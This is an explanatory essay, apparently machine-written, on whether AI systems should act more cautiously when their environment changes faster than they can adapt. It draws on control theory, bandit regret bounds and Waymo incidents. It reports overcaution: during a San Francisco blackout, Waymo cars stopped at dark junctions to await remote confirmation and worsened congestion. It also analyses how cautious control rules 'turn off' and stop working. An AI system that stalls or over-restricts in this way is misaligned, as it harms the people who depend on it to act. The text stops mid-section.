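# Should AI systems act more cautiously when the world changes faster than they can learn?

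## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system acts on a picture of the world that it builds from its training data, the text or sensor readings in front of it, and any notes it keeps. The world keeps changing while the system works, so this picture is always slightly out of date. That usually does no harm, but it becomes a problem when the world changes so fast that the system is still correcting for one change when the next arrives. Engineers call a setting nonstationary, or a changing environment, when the results of an action or the best action to take change over time. How a learner should behave in such a setting is an old problem in control engineering, statistics and economics. It has become a practical one for AI now that systems drive cars through cities and work on their own for days.

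Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had language models play Snake, a computer game in which a player steers a growing snake towards food and away from walls. The game kept running while the model was thinking, and if no move arrived in time, the snake continued in the same direction. One model reasoned for so long that the snake had moved by the time its plan was ready, and the plan steered the snake into a wall. Across three games, agents that planned in this way scored 0.92 out of 1 when they had 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of thinking per move, and 0.05 when they had 4,000.

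In this example, only the snake's position became outdated, but in harder cases the rules change too. Both kinds of change raise the question of whether a system should compare how fast the world is changing with how fast it can adapt, and act more cautiously when the world is changing faster. The snake example also gives a reason to doubt an easy yes, because the snake keeps moving even when the player hesitates.

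### How fast a system adapts, and by what routes

A system's adaptation speed is the size of the change it can adjust to, and act well again, within a given time. The definition includes both size and time because a system that recovers from a small change in a minute may need a week to recover from a big one. An early paper on simulated agents, *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, proposes measuring adaptation speed directly by introducing a sudden change and timing the recovery. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) applies much the same idea to evolving populations. It permanently shifts the probability of one state of the world from 0.40 to 0.60 and estimates how long each population takes to adjust. The early paper also explains why adaptation speed can't simply be increased. A learner with noisy observations has to average over many of them, and the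 more it averages, the more old data it still uses after the world has changed.

A language model of 2026 can take in new information most quickly through its context, the text it has in front of it when it answers. A fact added there takes effect at the model's next step without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one code library or correcting queries to one database. Keeping the model's earlier attempts in its context raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and updating the weights along the way as well raised it to 51.6%. However, agents that relied on past attempts often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work, which is risky when the setting may have changed. Updating the weights as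 well helped restore these checks.

Context has a limit (one million tokens, according to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*), so systems that run for long also keep notes outside it and fetch the relevant ones for each task, while the model itself does not change. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that revises a written skill after feedback, stores it and retrieves it later. The risk is that a rule from one family of bugs ends up in the instructions for another. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on the model Mistral Large with such a memory succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as one that could only look things up in a fixed collection. Web search works similarly, except that someone else has written the notes and may have kept them current.

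An AI agent's stored notes can become wrong when the world changes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this. In one task, an agent answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database and learns its odd naming conventions, but halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. Frontier models from the spring of 2026 often stuck to early, wrong beliefs despite feedback, and across the benchmark's six tasks the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. That system kept its whole history in context, and the dedicated memory tools did no better. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that agents also need to reason afresh when they act. In two small models, a note that a later event had made wrong kept influencing the agent's actions unless the agent did this.

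Retraining is the slowest way to update a model, but it changes the model most deeply. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a release date of 9 June 2026 and training data that end in January. Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with data that end in June. The knowledge in the weights was therefore at least four months old when Fable 5 was released and at least two months old when Fable 5.1 was. That knowledge keeps aging while a model is in use, and Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5.1 in service until September 2027 or later. Models are also taking on longer jobs. The announcement of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can do engineering work for days, long enough for a colleague's code or a security rule to change before the job ends.

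The same AI system adapts at several speeds. It can take in a fact within seconds if someone puts it in its context, but a habit stored in its weights takes months to change. The fast routes help only if the new information reaches the system.

### Drift, jumps and cycles

How hard a change is to follow depends on its shape as well as its pace. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, illustrates the main shapes with payment fraud. Fraudsters adjust their methods gradually over months (slow drift), a policy change sets off a wave of new tricks overnight (a sudden jump), and fraud rises every year around Black Friday (a predictable cycle). Specialists often divide drift further. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) both distinguish a period when the old and new patterns are both active from a change that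 happens in many small steps. The coarser division is enough for a question about caution.

When the world drifts slowly, a learner lags behind it by a roughly constant amount, which is acceptable if the lag is small. After a sudden jump, the learner is badly wrong for a while and then recovers if nothing else changes, so the danger lies in the interval. When changes repeat in a cycle, the learner can rely on memory instead of learning again. A fraud detector that has stored last November's pattern can switch to it the day it returns, even if the change is abrupt. Learners have trouble with changes they could not foresee, so a measure of how fast the world moves should exclude changes that a calendar predicts.

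The kind of change also matters. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) restates an old distinction between change in the inputs and change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If more customers start to shop at night, the fraud detector has to process unfamiliar purchases, but its rules may still hold. Those rules fail if night-time purchases that were once innocent become a sign of fraud, even though the purchases themselves can look ordinary. Some change is only apparent. In another task from Asawa and colleagues, an agent maps the radio transmitters in a frequency band from ninety scans. New signals keep appearing, but the same thirteen channels exist throughout, and only the number on the air varies. An agent that starts over from the latest scan misses the channels that are silent at that moment.

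### Five forms of caution

"Act more cautiously" is too vague to serve as an instruction, because a system can be cautious in several ways. It can take smaller actions, such as driving more slowly or trading less. It can return to a known default, or tighten its safety limits so that it refuses actions it would have accepted before. It can also experiment less and keep to actions whose results it knows, or ask someone else.

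Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, provides examples of most of these. Its software falls back on a known default at a dark traffic light, which it treats as a four-way stop. In May 2026 the company recalled 3,791 cars after one drove into a flooded road, and it tightened the limits on the weather they may operate in as an interim measure, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The defect was a case of the wrong caution, because the cars took a smaller action when they needed to stop. On faster roads they "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator. Stopping can cause problems too. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after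 robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams.

The forms can also work against each other. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a default for dark lights, but in some cases they asked a remote human to confirm that it was safe to go and waited at the junction for the answer. Answers usually come promptly, but Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests far exceeded their usual volume that evening, answers came late, and some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars that had halted in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one crew spent 53 minutes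 on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Each car was being careful individually, but it had to stand still while it asked for confirmation, and hundreds of cars were relying on the same pool of helpers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. Waymo responded to the blackout by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they would proceed "more decisively". An instruction to make such a system more cautious would also have had to specify which kind of caution it should give up.

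### Regret, baselines and the adaptation ratio

Researchers often score a learner by its regret, the reward it misses by not always taking the best action. Over $T$ steps,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t^{*} - r_t \right),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the learner obtained at step $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ the reward that the best action at that step would have brought. The best reward carries a time index because in a changing environment the best action moves. A courier who keeps to the bridge after roadworks have made the tunnel ten minutes quicker collects ten minutes of regret on every trip until he switches. Since regret is a total, a thousand small delays and one crash can come to the same figure, and a theorem about regret needs care when someone applies it to safety.

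A baseline is a known default way of acting, such as always taking the bridge, that one compares the learner's results with. A fallback is the action a system takes when it judges its preferred action too risky. The same routine may serve as both, but a baseline that did well last year can be a poor fallback today. In the game Snake, for example, the default is to keep going straight, which is harmless only while the way ahead is clear.

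The adaptation ratio is how fast a system needs to adapt divided by how fast it can. When the ratio is above 1, the system falls behind. If fraudsters change their methods every two weeks and a bank needs four weeks to retrain its detector, the ratio is 2. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, an older paper on groups of learning agents, already noted that a learner can track the most rewarding action as long as the environment changes slowly compared with the learner's own adaptation. The two speeds come close when the environment consists of other learners, and behaviour then becomes hard to predict. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turned the ratio into a number that a simulated car computes as it drives. The car divides the change it forecasts by the size of change from which it has recovered before.

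Outside such experiments, the ratio is less precisely defined. It depends on the method used to adapt. The same bank may be able to block one particular trick with a handwritten rule in an hour, and for that trick its ratio is far below 1. The ratio also depends on what counts as acting well again.

### Three positions

One view, which may be called the speed view, is that a ratio above 1 should by itself make a system more cautious. Tomashevskiy argues explicitly for this view, on the grounds that situations can become unsafe "not because they are inherently dangerous" but because the system cannot adapt to them in time. The best argument for it is that a system that has fallen behind bases its confidence on outdated data, so it can be most confident where it is most wrong. Comparing the two speeds gives a warning that does not depend on that confidence, although the system has to estimate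 both speeds, and those estimates can also become outdated.

According to the risk view, caution should depend on uncertainty and stakes, and the speed of change relative to learning matters only through its effect on them. A music recommender that is months behind its listeners' tastes annoys them, but that is little reason to make it cautious. A system that doses a drug needs care even when nothing around it is changing. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) reports a simulation that partly supports both views. In it, evolution set the learning rates of agents that moved between two environments. Faster switching favoured faster learning up to a point, beyond which the evolved learning rates fell, as the speed view would predict. When the cues were too unreliable to learn from, the agents stopped learning altogether and settled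 on behaviour midway between the two environments, which fits the risk view because uncertainty caused the change.

The urgency view gives the opposite advice, because fast change makes delay harmful and can call for earlier or stronger action. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on versions of Snake and Frogger that kept moving while it reasoned, and gave it each new position before it had finished reasoning. When they made the games eight times as fast, a model trained on games that wait lost at least 97% of its reward, while the model trained on moving games lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on. A third model, which acted at once without reasoning, was unaffected by the speed but scored low throughout, so acting quickly was not enough by itself. Unlike any of the five forms of caution, the training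 also raised the speed the system could handle and so lowered the ratio.

The risk view and the urgency view are compatible, since the harm from delay is one of the stakes. The speed view and the urgency view conflict wherever slowing down or asking does harm, as it did at the dark junctions in San Francisco. Distinguishing the speed view from the risk view requires holding the system's uncertainty and the stakes fixed, varying only the ratio, and checking whether the extra caution is still worthwhile.

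## Theory: how fast a world a learner can track

The simplest way to compare the world's speed with a learner's is to consider a single number that drifts. Suppose a shop wants to order the right amount of bread. The underlying level of demand changes each day by a random amount with variance $q$, so a larger $q$ means a faster-changing world. Each day's sales equal that level plus random noise with variance $r$, so a larger $r$ makes the level harder to estimate from sales.

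Let $P$ be the variance of the shop's error once it has seen the day's sales. Overnight the level drifts and the variance rises to $P+q$. The next day's sales bring it down again. Independent pieces of evidence add up in precision, the inverse of variance, so

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{P+q} + \frac{1}{r}.$$

After many days the overnight loss and the daytime gain balance. Setting $P_{\text{new}} = P$ gives $P^2 + qP - qr = 0$, and the positive solution is

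$$P = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}.$$

The Kalman filter achieves this error by moving the old estimate a fraction $P/r$ of the way towards the newest observation. With $r = 1$ that fraction equals $P$, so the second column of the table also gives the fraction the shop should use.

| Drift per step ($q$) | Error after observing | Error if the action takes effect 1 step later | Error if it takes effect 10 steps later |
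|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 1,001 |

When the drift grows ten thousand times larger, the error after observing grows only about tenfold. That error can never exceed $r$, because the shop can always go by today's sales alone. The error rises steadily as the world changes faster, with no threshold at which the learner suddenly loses track.

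Delay adds far more error, because an order that arrives $d$ days later has to match the level on that later day, and by then the level has drifted by a further $dq$. At $q = 1$, a ten-day delay causes 94% of the error. Better learning cannot remove this error, since it comes from changes that happen after the shop places its order. Anything that lengthens the time between observing and acting adds to $d$, including long reasoning and waiting for a human to confirm.

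The damage from delay is bounded if something pulls the level back towards a long-run average. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, use a model of this kind, in which each deviation from the average is a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous one plus a random shock. The best forecast of the deviation $d$ steps ahead is $\alpha^d$ times the current estimate, so the forecast level approaches the average as the delay grows. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $q = r = 1$, a delay of ten steps gives an error of about 4.7, compared with 10.6 for a quantity that wanders freely and has no long-run average to return to. When there is such an average, it is a sensible default for a learner whose information is old.

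### Noise against lag

The shop could calculate the best weight because it knew $q$ and $r$. Most learning systems don't know these values and instead correct themselves using a step size that someone has chosen. Engineers have studied this case since the 1960s in adaptive filters, which continually adjust a set of numerical weights to do jobs such as removing echo from a telephone line. After each error, the standard method, least mean squares (LMS), moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced that error. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, works on the same principle.

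Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, split the avoidable error of such a filter into two parts. One part is noise: a filter that takes large steps reacts to random fluctuations as if they meant something, and this error is proportional to the speed of adaptation. The other is lag, the distance by which the filter trails a moving target, and it is inversely proportional to that speed. For the drifting number, with a small step size $\mu$, the sum is approximately

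$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mu r + \frac{q}{\mu}\right).$$

The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, at $\mu = \sqrt{q/r}$, where it equals $\sqrt{qr}$. With $q = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, the best step is about 0.1, and the exact error is 0.095, the same as the Kalman filter's. A step ten times smaller raises the error to 0.50, almost all of it from lag, while a step five times larger raises it to 0.34, almost all of it from noise.

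The rule holds beyond this example. *A Unified Approach to the Steady-State and Tracking Analyses of Adaptive Filters* (Yousef and Sayed, 2001) shows that, for a whole family of filters, random drift adds just one term to the equation for the long-run error. *Random Euler Complex-Valued Nonlinear Filters* (2018) finds the same pattern in a nonlinear filter, where the best step size is proportional to drift divided by noise and the smallest excess error is proportional to drift times noise. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) derives the LMS result from a more general theorem. These analyses assume that the drift is random and independent of the learner, which is not true when a fraudster studies the detector and adapts to it.

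Specialists call $\sqrt{q/r}$ the degree of nonstationarity (for a filter with many weights, it compares the output error that one step of drift causes with the noise). It is the quantity in this field most similar to the adaptation ratio. Its inverse is roughly the number of observations worth remembering, which is ten when $q = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, and about one when $q = r$. When the degree of nonstationarity is well above 1, averaging over past observations barely improves the estimate.

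Because noise is in the denominator, the degree of nonstationarity rises when observations become less noisy, even if the world changes no faster. *Reconfigurable Structures for Direct Equalisation in Mobile Receivers* (2014) illustrates this with simulated radio receivers, varying the drift of the radio channel over a thousandfold range at three levels of signal quality. When the signal was poor, noise dominated the error and the speed of drift made little difference. When it was good, lag became much more important. Less noise also lowers the total error, so a system that became more cautious whenever the degree of nonstationarity rose would sometimes be reacting to a better sensor.

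### The time it takes to notice a jump

If the world stays still for long periods and then jumps, a learner can do better than forgetting at a constant rate. It can keep all its data until it detects a change, then start over. Detecting a change is difficult because one surprising observation might be noise.

The standard test keeps a running score. Each observation adds to the score if it fits a changed world better than the old one and subtracts if it fits worse, and the score never drops below zero. After a real change the score climbs on average by $I$ per observation, where $I$ is the information that each observation carries about the change. The alarm goes off at a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. A classical result in statistics says that when false alarms are rare, no test can do much better than a delay of

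$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{mean time between false alarms})}{I}.$$

If the average of normally distributed data shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, then $I = \delta^2/2$. For a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the delay is $6.9/0.5$, or about 14 steps. A shift half as large takes about 55 steps to detect.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate, even a large change in that rate has a modest effect on the delay. Accepting ten times as many false alarms, one per 100 steps instead of one per 1,000, shortens the delay only from about 14 steps to 9. More informative observations help much more, since doubling $I$ halves the delay.

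A system that becomes cautious only when it detects a change has no protection during those 14 steps. If the world jumps every 20 steps, the system is unprotected most of the time. It can limit the damage by always being somewhat careful, which makes it perform worse in quiet periods, or by using outside warnings, such as the information about power cuts that Waymo now gives its cars. The alarm also indicates only that something has changed, so the system still has to learn what to do instead.

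### How much change a learner can afford

The shop saw the sales figures no matter what it ordered. Many learners see only the results of their own choices, which makes a changing world harder to track. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. At each step, the learner picks one of $K$ actions, called arms, and observes only that arm's reward. An arm that was poor last month may now be the best, but the learner won't find out unless it tries that arm again.

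Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure change by a variation budget $V$. At each step they take the largest change in any arm's average reward, and the sum of these changes over $T$ steps may not exceed $V$. The world may spend its budget gradually or in sudden shocks. They proved that whatever strategy the learner uses, some world within the budget forces a regret of at least

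$$C\,(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

where $C$ is a constant. They also constructed a strategy that matches this up to a logarithmic factor in the number of arms.

The proof constructs a world that changes just before the learner can work it out. It divides time into blocks, and in each block one randomly chosen arm has an average reward $\varepsilon$ higher than the others. In a block of $n$ steps, a learner can't reliably identify the good arm if $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/n}$ or less, so it loses roughly $\varepsilon$ per step. Each of the $T/n$ blocks uses about $\varepsilon$ of the budget, so $\varepsilon T/n$ can be at most $V$. The largest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies both conditions is about $(KV/T)^{1/3}$, and multiplying by $T$ gives the bound. In one example, 64 steps are divided into four blocks of 16, and the good arm has an average reward of 0.75 while the others have 0.5.

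The unavoidable loss per step grows with the cube root of the average change, so it doubles when the world changes eight times as fast. If the total change grows in proportion to time, the loss per step never shrinks, however long the learner practises.

A learner must forget old data to track a changing world, but how it forgets matters little. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that a learner can reach the best possible order of regret by starting over at regular intervals, using only a recent window of data, or giving older data gradually less weight. Besbes and colleagues conclude that a learner should experiment more in a changing world because old observations lose their value. This conflicts with one of the five forms of caution, experimenting less. But Min and Russo show that when the best action changes too fast to learn, a learner can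 do better by aiming at a slower-moving target.

### When the world moves but the best action does not

One weakness of a variation budget as a measure of speed is that it counts every change in rewards, including those that don't affect what the learner should do. If a holiday doubles the sales of every advertisement on a website, the change uses up part of the budget, but the best advertisement may stay the same.

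Min and Russo avoid this by looking only at the sequence of best actions, $A_1^*, A_2^*, \ldots, A_T^*$. Their theorem needs two quantities. The entropy rate $\bar{H}$ of the sequence is the average uncertainty per step about which actions will be best. It is low if the best action seldom changes, or if it changes predictably. The information ratio $\Gamma$ is the price of learning, calculated as the square of the expected regret in a step divided by the information that the step yields about the best action. (They take the highest value over all steps.)

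Write $\Delta_t$ for the expected regret at step $t$ and $G_t$ for the information gained there. The definition of $\Gamma$ gives $\Delta_t \le \sqrt{\Gamma G_t}$. Adding up all the steps and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma\, T \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t}.$$

No learner can gain more information about the sequence of best actions than the sequence contains, so the sum on the right is at most $T\bar{H}$. Dividing by $T$ gives Min and Russo's Theorem 1:

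$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma \, \bar{H}}.$$

The entropy rate measures how much new information the learner needs at each step to keep up with the world, and the information ratio measures how much reward the learner gives up to get it. Thompson sampling, a widely used method that picks each action with the probability that it is currently the best, has an information ratio of at most $2\sigma^2 K$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the rewards. If the learner can see what every action would have earned without taking it, as a small investor can by reading share prices, the factor $K$ disappears and the learner can keep up with a world that changes faster.

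The entropy rate is easier to understand through the effective time horizon $\tau$, the average time the best action stays the best. The chance that the best action changes at any given step is $1/\tau$. Apart from logarithmic factors, Thompson sampling's regret per step is at most $\sigma\sqrt{K/\tau}$, so the best action must stay the best four times as long for this bound to halve. Min and Russo also prove a matching lower bound. For any $\tau$ of at least $K$ steps, they construct a world where the best action again changes about as soon as a learner could identify it, and every algorithm's regret per step is at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{K/\tau}$.

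Their example with two arms shows how different this measure is from raw volatility. Each arm's reward is the sum of a common part, which fluctuates on a time scale of about 10 steps and affects both arms equally, and an individual part with a time scale of 50 steps. The rewards vary a lot, yet in the run they plot, the best arm changes only five times in 1,000 steps. The effective time horizon is about $\pi \times 50$, or 157 steps, and the bound on the entropy rate is less than 0.06 bits per step, compared with 1 bit for an unpredictable choice between two arms. In simulations, the regret depended on the time scale of the individual part and hardly at all on that of the common part. This held for Thompson sampling with full knowledge of how the world changes and for simpler versions that used only the last 10, 50 or 100 observations.

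The same holds for a news site that chooses among 25 articles. In the Yahoo data that Min and Russo describe, an article stays available for 17.9 hours on average, so one is replaced about every 43 minutes. But most new articles are not the best of the 25, and Min and Russo's formula implies that the best article changes only about every ten hours.

Even the effective time horizon can make a problem look harder than it is. In a system with a strong daily rhythm, the best action might change almost every hour, which gives a horizon of about one step. If the rhythm is known, those changes carry little new information and the entropy rate can stay low. The entropy rate can also be misleading. It is high when two arms are almost equally good and the better one keeps changing, even though choosing the wrong arm loses almost no reward. Min and Russo deal with this case by measuring how much each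 arm's shortfall from the best arm varies. This gives a cube-root bound like that of Besbes and colleagues, but without counting the variation that all arms share.

Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to questions of caution. The first is that the learner knows the statistical law by which the world changes, which a system facing an unfamiliar crisis does not. The second, more important assumption is that the learner's actions don't affect how the world develops, so a bad choice loses some reward but doesn't make the next step worse.

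### When errors grow

When a car starts to skid, each mistake makes the next one harder to correct. Control engineers ask whether any controller can keep such a system stable, with its deviations bounded. Xue and Guo, in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for adaptive stabilizability of jump linear systems* (2004), answered this for systems that jump at random between modes the controller can't observe directly. They state their condition as a set of matrix equations, but a one-dimensional case illustrates it.

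Suppose a deviation $x$ grows by a factor $a$ at each step. In one mode it stays on the same side, and in the other it swings to the opposite side. The controller finds out after each step which mode the system was in, and the mode flips with probability $p$ before the next. The controller assumes that the last mode continues and cancels a fraction $g$ of the movement it expects. If the mode has stayed the same, the remaining deviation is $a(1-g)x$ in size, and if the mode has flipped, it is $a(1+g)x$. The average squared deviation is therefore multiplied at each step by

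$$a^2\left[(1-p)(1-g)^2 + p(1+g)^2\right].$$

This factor is smallest when $g = 1-2p$, where it equals $4a^2p(1-p)$. The controller can keep the average squared deviation bounded only if this minimum is below 1.

For a deviation that doubles at each step ($a = 2$), the limit is a flip in about 6.7% of steps, or one in fifteen. A controller that always corrects at full strength fails at 6.25%, so smaller corrections help only a little. If the mode flips in 10% of steps, the squared deviation grows by a factor of 1.6 per step at full strength, 1.44 at the best strength, and 4 if the controller does nothing. So the best response to a less predictable world is to act slightly less strongly, and doing nothing is much worse than either correction.

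The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$. A mode that flips in 95% of steps is as easy to handle as one that flips in 5%, because the controller can expect the flip. The hardest case is $p = 0.5$, when knowing the last mode doesn't help predict the next. The best correction is then zero, and no controller can keep a deviation that grows on its own bounded.

Learning can also fail when the world's rules don't change. Li and Guo (2008), in *A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization*, study a system with fixed but unknown parameters in which a large deviation $y$ grows to roughly $|y|^b$ at each step. Earlier work had shown that a controller can stabilise it only if $b$ is below 4. Li and Guo proved that this limit falls to 3 if the strength of the controller's effect on the system is also unknown. In their proof, the logarithm of each new record deviation is at most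 about $b+1$ times the difference between the logarithms of the previous two. Sustained growth by a factor $\lambda$ would then require $\lambda^2 = (b+1)(\lambda-1)$, which has no real solution when $b$ is below 3. Above the limit, each new observation still improves the estimate of the parameters, but the deviation grows faster than the estimate improves.

The limits in Li and Guo's paper apply to every possible controller that acts at fixed intervals, so no form of caution can get around them. But Li and Guo note that comparable systems become controllable when the controller can observe and act often enough, or continuously. A designer who expects errors to grow this fast therefore has to make the controller observe and act more often, or keep the system out of situations where errors grow this fast.

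### Which rate of change matters

The world's speed in the adaptation ratio should therefore be the rate at which the best action changes in ways that the system can't foresee and that lead to worse results if it misses them. Raw volatility is a poor substitute because it can be high when the best action hardly changes, as with the two arms, and low just before a single rule change that makes the old best action harmful. The system's own speed depends on how much each observation reveals and how soon an action takes effect. Where errors grow by themselves, the ratio also has to include how fast they grow, because a lag that is harmless in a recommender system can be fatal in a skidding car.

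With those definitions, a ratio above 1 is a good sign that a system will do worse than one that took the best action at every step. It doesn't follow that the system would do better by being cautious. Regret compares a learner with an ideal that no learner can reach, and a cautious system may also fail to track the changes. In the unstable system, for example, even the best controller fails past the limit, but it takes longer to fail than a controller that does nothing.

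## Theory: acting less strongly on an uncertain model

The best controller for the unstable system corrected at slightly less than full strength, because it could not be sure which mode would come next. How much weaker an action should be depends on how well the controller knows the action's effect. Suppose a controller has to bring a deviation $x$ to zero, and an action $u$ shifts the deviation by $bu$. With random noise $e$ of variance $r$, the next deviation is

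$$x' = x + bu + e.$$

In a heated room, $x$ could be the distance from the target temperature, $u$ the change in the heater's setting and $b$ the number of degrees one notch adds. The controller has only an estimate $m$ of $b$, with variance $p$.

Under certainty equivalence, a controller acts as if its estimate were true. Here it would choose $u = -x/m$, which removes the deviation if $b$ equals $m$. For some problems no rule does better. The shop that orders bread gets the smallest average squared error by ordering its best estimate of demand, however uncertain that estimate is. Certainty equivalence has also done well in industry. Åström's lecture *Adaptive Control* (2020) describes a 1973 trial in which a computer in Lund used it to run an ore crusher 1,400 km away in Kiruna, and production rose by 15%.

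Uncertainty about the action's effect, $b$, is harder to handle than uncertainty about the level of demand, because the action multiplies any error in $b$. Klenske and Hennig (2015) note in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that certainty equivalence often overshoots badly at the start of a run or after the effect has changed.

### The cautious rule

The average squared deviation after one action is

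$$E[x'^2] = (x + mu)^2 + p\,u^2 + r.$$

The first term is the deviation that would remain if the estimate were right. The second is the price of acting on an uncertain effect, and it grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $m(x + mu) + pu = 0$, so the best single action is

$$u = -\frac{m\,x}{m^2 + p}.$$

Engineers call this the cautious rule, and the economist William Brainard applied the same algebra to monetary policy. The rule multiplies the certainty-equivalent action by $m^2/(m^2+p)$. The table shows results for $m = 1$. Its last two columns give the average squared deviation that remains, excluding noise, as a multiple of $x^2$. With no action, this multiple would be 1.

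| Variance of the estimate ($p$) | Chance that the action pushes the wrong way | Strength of the cautious action | Left after full strength | Left after the cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 37% | 10% | 9 | 0.90 |

At $p = 1$, acting at full strength is no better than doing nothing, and at $p = 9$ it is nine times worse. The cautious action is always better than doing nothing, but only by 10% at $p = 9$.

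The rule contains the uncertainty $p$ but not the speed of change. Two controllers with the same estimate and the same uncertainty should therefore act equally strongly at the next step, even if the effect is drifting much faster for one of them. This supports the risk view when only the next step counts.

### The turn-off phenomenon

Over more than one step, the cautious rule has a serious flaw, because it ignores what an action teaches. After acting, the controller sees how far the deviation has moved, which is $bu + e$. Dividing by $u$ gives an observation of $b$ with noise variance $r/u^2$. Precisions add up as they did for the shop, and if $b$ then drifts by a random amount with variance $q$, the new variance is

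$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1/p + u^2/r} + q = \frac{p\,r}{r + u^2 p} + q.$$

The precision gained from an action is $u^2/r$, so a half-strength action yields a quarter as much as a full-strength one. At 10% strength, a controller needs a hundred steps to gain as much precision as one full-strength action provides.

To isolate the effect, we fix the deviation at $x = 0.5$ and the estimate at $m = 1$, and set $r = 1$ and $q = 0.5$.

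| Step | Variance before acting | Strength of the action | Variance removed by learning | Variance added by drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 57% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 33% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.90 | 20% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The controller's estimate starts with fairly low variance, but its first action is small and teaches it little. Drift then raises the variance, so the controller acts more weakly and learns too little to offset the next drift. Putting the cautious action into the formula for $p_{\text{new}}$ shows that learning always removes less than $m^2x^2/r$ of variance per step, which is 0.25 here. If drift adds more than that, the variance keeps growing. With the same numbers, a controller that always acts at full strength ends up with a variance of about 1.7, although its actions are then so unreliable that they do more harm than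 good.

Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) is about this loop, in which the controller in effect switches itself off. The episode usually ends because uncorrected disturbances accumulate. The controller acts in proportion to the deviation, so once the deviation is large enough, even a cautious controller acts strongly enough to improve its estimate. It then returns to normal strength until the next episode.

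How long this takes depends on the estimated effect. Without correction, $x^2$ grows by about $r$ per step, so $m^2x^2/r$ exceeds $q$ after roughly $q/m^2$ steps. With $m = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, one ordinary disturbance is enough. With $m = 0.1$, it takes about 50 steps, during which the deviation goes almost uncorrected. Ritschel (2026) likewise teaches in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a course at the Technical University of Denmark, that turn-off usually happens when the effect or the control signal is small. Ritschel concludes that the cautious rule is useful when the effect is constant or nearly so, but "unsuitable for general time-varying systems". The rule therefore works worst in the changing environments where, according to the speed view, AI systems should be more cautious.

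### Steering and probing at once

If the estimate is exactly zero, the cautious controller never acts, however large the deviation becomes. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated such a case with two actions. A known push drove the system away from its target at each step, and the controller's estimate of $b$ was zero with a variance of 0.5. Certainty equivalence and a cautious rule both set the first action to zero, because a push in either direction was equally likely to help. This gave no information about $b$, so the second action was also zero, and the average cost was 24.10. The best first action had a size of 1.67. It was as likely to do harm as good, but it revealed the sign of $b$ in time for the second action, and the average cost fell to 17.60.

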